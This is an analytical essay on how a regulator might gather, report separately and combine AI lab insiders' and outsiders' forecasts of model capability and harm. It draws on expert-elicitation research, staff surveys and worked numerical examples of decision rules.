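In September 2026, Dario Amodei used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see private evidence without being employees. If they also gave forecasts, a forecast organiser could get some of the knowledge insiders have, with less of the financial interest.

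The weighting formula gave employees half the weight when their private information removed as much error as their bias and noise added. An evaluator with the same information but only a third of the bias and noise would get three quarters of the weight. The actual gain would depend on what evaluators can see and are free to report.

For its review of the Opus 4.6 risk report, a small METR team received an unpublished document with details of the evidence and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared online channel. The review took about seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April 2026. The team found an unanswered survey question that nobody could have known about from Anthropic's public statement alone, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report as a result.

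The arrangement also limited METR's independence. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication, though it did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. A veto matters even if a company never uses it, because readers of several favourable reviews might wonder whether the company had blocked an unfavourable one.

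An embedded evaluator would therefore need the right to publish a probability even when the evidence behind it must stay secret. The evaluator's income and continued access also should not depend on the forecast. Otherwise the evaluator might learn to avoid forecasts the company dislikes, and the organiser would have replaced one conflict of interest with another. The EU's rule already covers part of this problem, because it can disqualify someone from the panel if a contract with an AI company could affect their independence.

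## When should insider and outsider forecasts be reported separately?

Separate figures are most useful when insiders and outsiders disagree by enough to change a decision, especially if they have different ideas about how AI develops. A combined figure hides that disagreement and may be one that nobody believes. But an agency must either act or not, so someone still has to turn the two figures into one decision.

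### The case against combining

Climate researchers faced this problem decades before AI forecasters did. Keith (1996) raised it in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, a year after he and Granger Morgan published a set of climate experts' judgements. Morgan argues in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that it is generally better to show the range of experts' judgements than to combine them. He adds that if the experts use very different models of the science, the combined result may not adequately represent anyone's view.

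Morgan also wants the expert group to include every major school of thought, whatever its share of the field. If an organiser recruits AI forecasters this way, the number who hold a view is only weak evidence of how likely it is to be right, and an equally weighted average of their forecasts has no clear meaning.

Combining the two groups' forecasts can even produce a figure outside the range of their views. Suppose outsiders give a model a 20 percent chance of passing the danger threshold and a 20 percent chance of causing serious harm if it does. Insiders say 65 percent and 4 percent, because they expect rapid progress but trust their safeguards. The chance of both is 4 percent according to the outsiders and 2.6 percent according to the insiders. If the organiser averages each step first, the results are 42.5 and 12 percent, which multiply to 5.1 percent, a figure both groups would consider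 too high. Morgan says that nobody should combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model, and multiplying two uncertain quantities is a simple non-linear model.

A consensus can also look more certain than its members are. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan compares his interviews with individual scientists to the conclusions of the UN's climate panel and suggests that the panel's ranges are often narrower than the scientists' own. He advises the panel to collect each author's judgement before the authors start working together.

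### The case for one number

Some decisions need a single figure. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on predicting how long patients will live, accepts that decision makers can sometimes study experts' answers separately. But it says analysts often have to combine them, for example when a larger model needs one input and testing every expert's version would produce too many scenarios. In the AI example, the organiser could run the calculation for each group and average the results, which gives 3.3 percent.

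The mean forecast's Brier score is also always lower, and so better, than the average of the individual scores, by exactly the variance of the forecasts. For the ten forecasters, the difference is 0.054. The mean scores 0.366 against an individual average of 0.420 if the model passes the threshold, and 0.156 against 0.210 if it does not.

Five of the ten people will be more accurate than the mean if the model passes, and the other five will be if it does not. Over many questions, the mean will be more accurate than most of them, unless the same people are repeatedly closer to the outcome. If insiders were right most of the time, readers would do better to use the insiders' figure, but they could discover this only if the organiser had recorded insiders' and outsiders' forecasts separately.

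*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, which compared experts' judgements about river restoration, suggests that large differences may reflect different schools of thought and that it may be best to test how each view affects the decision. The insiders' median of 65 percent and the outsiders' 20 percent lead to different decisions if the trigger is 33 percent. If the trigger were 15 or 70 percent, both would lead to the same decision, and the agency would not need to settle which group was right.

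### What a separate report should contain

A useful report would let a reader reconstruct the comparison. For the ten-person example, with the invented harm forecasts added, it might look like this:

| | Outsiders | Lab insiders |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 6 | 4 |
| Median chance that the model passes | 20% | 65% |
| Lowest and highest answers | 10–40% | 50–80% |
| Median chance of serious harm if it passes | 20% | 4% |
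| Main reason given | Slow progress on public tests | Strong results from an unreleased model |

The range matters because two groups' medians can differ even when most of their forecasts overlap. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within their groups than between them, but in this example the two groups' forecasts do not overlap at all.

Capability and harm need separate rows. A reader who saw only the chance of both occurring, 4 percent for one group and 2.6 percent for the other, might conclude that the groups nearly agreed.

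The report should also define an insider and say how many people declined to take part. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) do this well in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Of those interviewed, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The paper names the five companies it counts as frontier developers and plots each interviewee's position by type of employer.

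Most of the current laboratory staff saw a clear path to AI that can automate AI research. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Former staff had mixed views, and grouping them with current staff would have hidden this. However, the groups are very small, and the researchers used Claude, an Anthropic model, to help classify people's positions.

In the interviews, one former laboratory researcher said that people inside the companies had watched earlier arguments against fast progress turn out to be false. More sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies have investors to impress. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one PhD student said that people who discuss runaway AI progress risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Outsiders can therefore also have something to lose from an honest forecast, and a report that lists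 only the insiders' interests would leave this out.

### Small groups, worried staff and their employers

Separate reporting divides a pool into smaller groups, which makes each median less certain. If 25 insiders are a random sample of laboratory staff, the organiser can be about 95 percent confident that the median for all staff lies between the eighth-lowest and eighth-highest answers. The organiser can easily publish this interval beside the median, but it does not account for possible differences between people who agree to take part and those who refuse.

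Small groups also make it easier to identify people. Thirty insiders divided by five companies and three levels of seniority would leave an average of two people in each cell. Even a single average can reveal one person's forecast. If 30 insiders have a mean of 40 percent, and the mean falls to 39 percent after one leaves, anyone can calculate that this person's forecast was 69 percent. An organiser can reduce this risk by publishing medians, setting a minimum group size and not updating the figures each time someone joins or leaves.

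Organisers find it hard to check people's identities while protecting them. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers, runs an anonymous survey of frontier laboratory staff about how they raise concerns. It advises people to use a personal device and a private network, and lets them leave out their employer's name. To detect impostors, it asks trivial questions that only staff should be able to answer and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the survey. AIWI also promises not to compare companies, which gives staff one less reason to make their employer look good. A forecast organiser, however, might need that comparison.

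A laboratory can easily confirm who its employees are, but employees may not want the laboratory to see their answers. Anthropic ran small staff surveys on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then polled 130 people for its Mythos model over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Even if the company promised anonymity, an employee might hesitate to give an alarming answer through a system that the company runs.

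METR (2026) called on AI companies in May to run better internal surveys and offered to help. It had just asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work, and it wanted to repeat the survey inside major AI companies with the same methods. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed had responded, and a company with direct access to its staff could get a much higher response rate. METR also recommended asking managers or productivity researchers, who may see the overall effect more clearly than individual programmers. Asking managers has a drawback for risk forecasts, because they may also care more about how the published figure affects the company.

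METR's questions were about productivity, but laboratories could use the same approach for forecasts of capability and harm. A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that outside researchers write a survey for laboratory leaders to give their staff, which would prevent the company from choosing convenient wording. An outside body could also collect the answers and agree with the company beforehand to publish them whatever the results.

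Open letters are a poor substitute for such polls. In July 2026, AI company staff signed a letter asking for government support for an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its staff numbers on LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8 percent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These figures don't show how many others agreed but did not sign, perhaps because they had not read the letter or did not want their employer to see their names.

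### What can a gap reveal?

Insider and outsider forecasts can differ for several reasons. Which reasons are plausible depends on the question and on which group's forecast is higher.

| Question | If insiders are higher | If insiders are lower |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | They have seen strong results, they joined because they expected fast progress, or they want to attract investors | They have seen models fail, or they want to avoid a regulatory trigger |
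| Harm | They have seen worrying behaviour, or they joined because they feared AI | They know about unpublished safeguards, or they want to avoid regulation |

In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. They may have answered more accurately because they knew of METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. They may also have relied too heavily on that finding, or their work may have benefited less from AI. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey could not show which was correct.

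A forecast is stronger evidence when it goes against the forecaster's interest. Suppose an observer thinks a laboratory's unpublished safety tests are equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. Employees who have seen alarming results give a high forecast of harm 40 percent of the time, and a low one the rest of the time to protect the company. Employees who have seen reassuring results give a high forecast only 5 percent of the time. A high forecast from an employee then raises the observer's probability that the results are alarming from 50 to 89 percent, while a low forecast reduces it only to 39 percent.

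Self-selection weakens this inference. If a quarter of the staff had joined because they feared AI and would give a high forecast whatever the tests showed, a high forecast would raise the probability that the test results were alarming to only 66 percent.

Several insiders have recently given high estimates of harm from AI. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50 percent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, in which both took part.

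These figures can't serve as an insiders' median. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews. SMARTmania reports a survey by AI Impacts in which 1,489 people gave a median of 10 percent for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That question covers more outcomes than extinction, but the result suggests that Nanda's minimum is not unusual among people who study AI. His answer may go against his employer's interest and still not show a gap between insiders and outsiders.

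Insiders may also give lower risk estimates in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, denied that warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If he is right, comparing insiders' interviews with outsiders' anonymous survey answers would understate how worried insiders are.

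Critics doubt that warnings hurt the companies much. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that laboratories have issued them for years while their business became very lucrative, and quotes a New York Assembly member's complaint that technology companies often pay lobbyists to argue the opposite of their public message. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind herself invited suspicion because a laboratory pays her. An observer can ask what a person gave up by speaking, which in Coxon's case was his job. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 percent. He was both warning the public and describing what his company's technology might soon do.

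Insiders who make alarming forecasts but keep their jobs can still be sincere. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists three reasons why worried people keep building AI: they think the benefits outweigh the risks, they believe nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and they expect rivals to continue if they stop.

Organisers can look for bias in insiders' forecasts by asking about the same ability in two ways. If insiders say a model will probably fail a test that would trigger regulation if the model passed, the organiser could also ask whether it will pass a commercial test of the same skill. Insiders who want to avoid regulation but attract customers have a reason to give a low probability of passing the first test and a high probability of passing the second. If they give low probabilities for both, their forecasts are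 more believable.

### Turning two figures into one decision

The agency should choose a rule for using the two medians before it sees them. The next table applies four possible rules to the ten-person example and to the same example with the groups' forecasts swapped.

| Rule | Outsiders 20%, insiders 65% | Outsiders 65%, insiders 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders alone decide | Does not act | Acts |
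| Either group can trigger action | Acts | Acts |
| Both groups must be above the trigger | Does not act | Does not act |
| A wide gap across the trigger leads to a demand for evidence | Asks for evidence | Asks for evidence |

For the last rule, the agency might define a wide gap as 20 points or more. A gap that does not cross the trigger would not affect its decision.

The rules make different kinds of error. Suppose the outsiders' median is above 33 percent in 60 percent of cases where a model will pass the danger threshold, and in 10 percent of cases where it won't. For the insiders' median, these shares are 70 and 20 percent. Suppose also that the groups' errors are independent, that every disagreement is wide enough to count, and that the evidence settles four out of five disagreements correctly.

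The final column below gives each rule's average cost as a share of the loss the agency is trying to prevent. The averages are for a case in which one model in three passes, every model that passes causes the loss unless the agency acts, and the safeguards cost a third as much as the loss. Always acting and never acting would each cost 33 percent of the loss.

| Rule | Acts on models that will pass | Acts on models that will not pass | Average cost |
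|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders alone | 60% | 10% | 22% |
| Either group | 88% | 28% | 20% |
| Both groups | 42% | 2% | 24% |
| Demand for evidence | 79% | 7% | 17% |

If outsiders alone decide, the agency will miss dangers that are visible only inside a laboratory. A company could exploit this rule by keeping worrying results secret, without anyone having to submit a false forecast.

Letting either group trigger action leads to more unnecessary safeguards. If the two outsiders who said 20 percent were campaigners and said 100 instead, the median of the six outsiders' forecasts would rise to 35, and the agency would have to act. Staff at one laboratory could also overstate the danger of a rival's model. But the rule gives a company's staff a reason not to exaggerate their own model's abilities to please investors, since a high forecast would bring safeguards.

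Requiring both groups to agree prevents most false alarms but misses more than half of the dangerous models. It also lets insiders block a decision that outsiders support. The two insiders with the highest forecasts could do this by reporting zero, which would lower the insiders' median from 65 to 25 percent.

Demanding evidence does best in this calculation only because the evidence is usually decisive. The evidence has to settle about 70 percent of disagreements correctly for this approach to produce fewer errors of both kinds than using outsiders alone. The calculation also leaves out the harm that waiting could cause. Insiders could avoid the demand by copying the outsiders' forecast, so the organiser should keep each group's answers secret until both have finished. A company could also delay handing over its results until it had released the model. The agency could prevent this by setting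 a deadline and acting on the higher median if the company missed it.

This rule suits capability questions best, because an independent evaluator can often repeat a test. When the groups disagree about the chance of extinction this century, the agency can ask for their reasons, but a test is unlikely to settle the disagreement. Morgan cautions that people can know a lot about a subject without being able to predict it, particularly when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. If that is true of AI catastrophe, neither group's forecast may be accurate enough to trigger a decision by itself.
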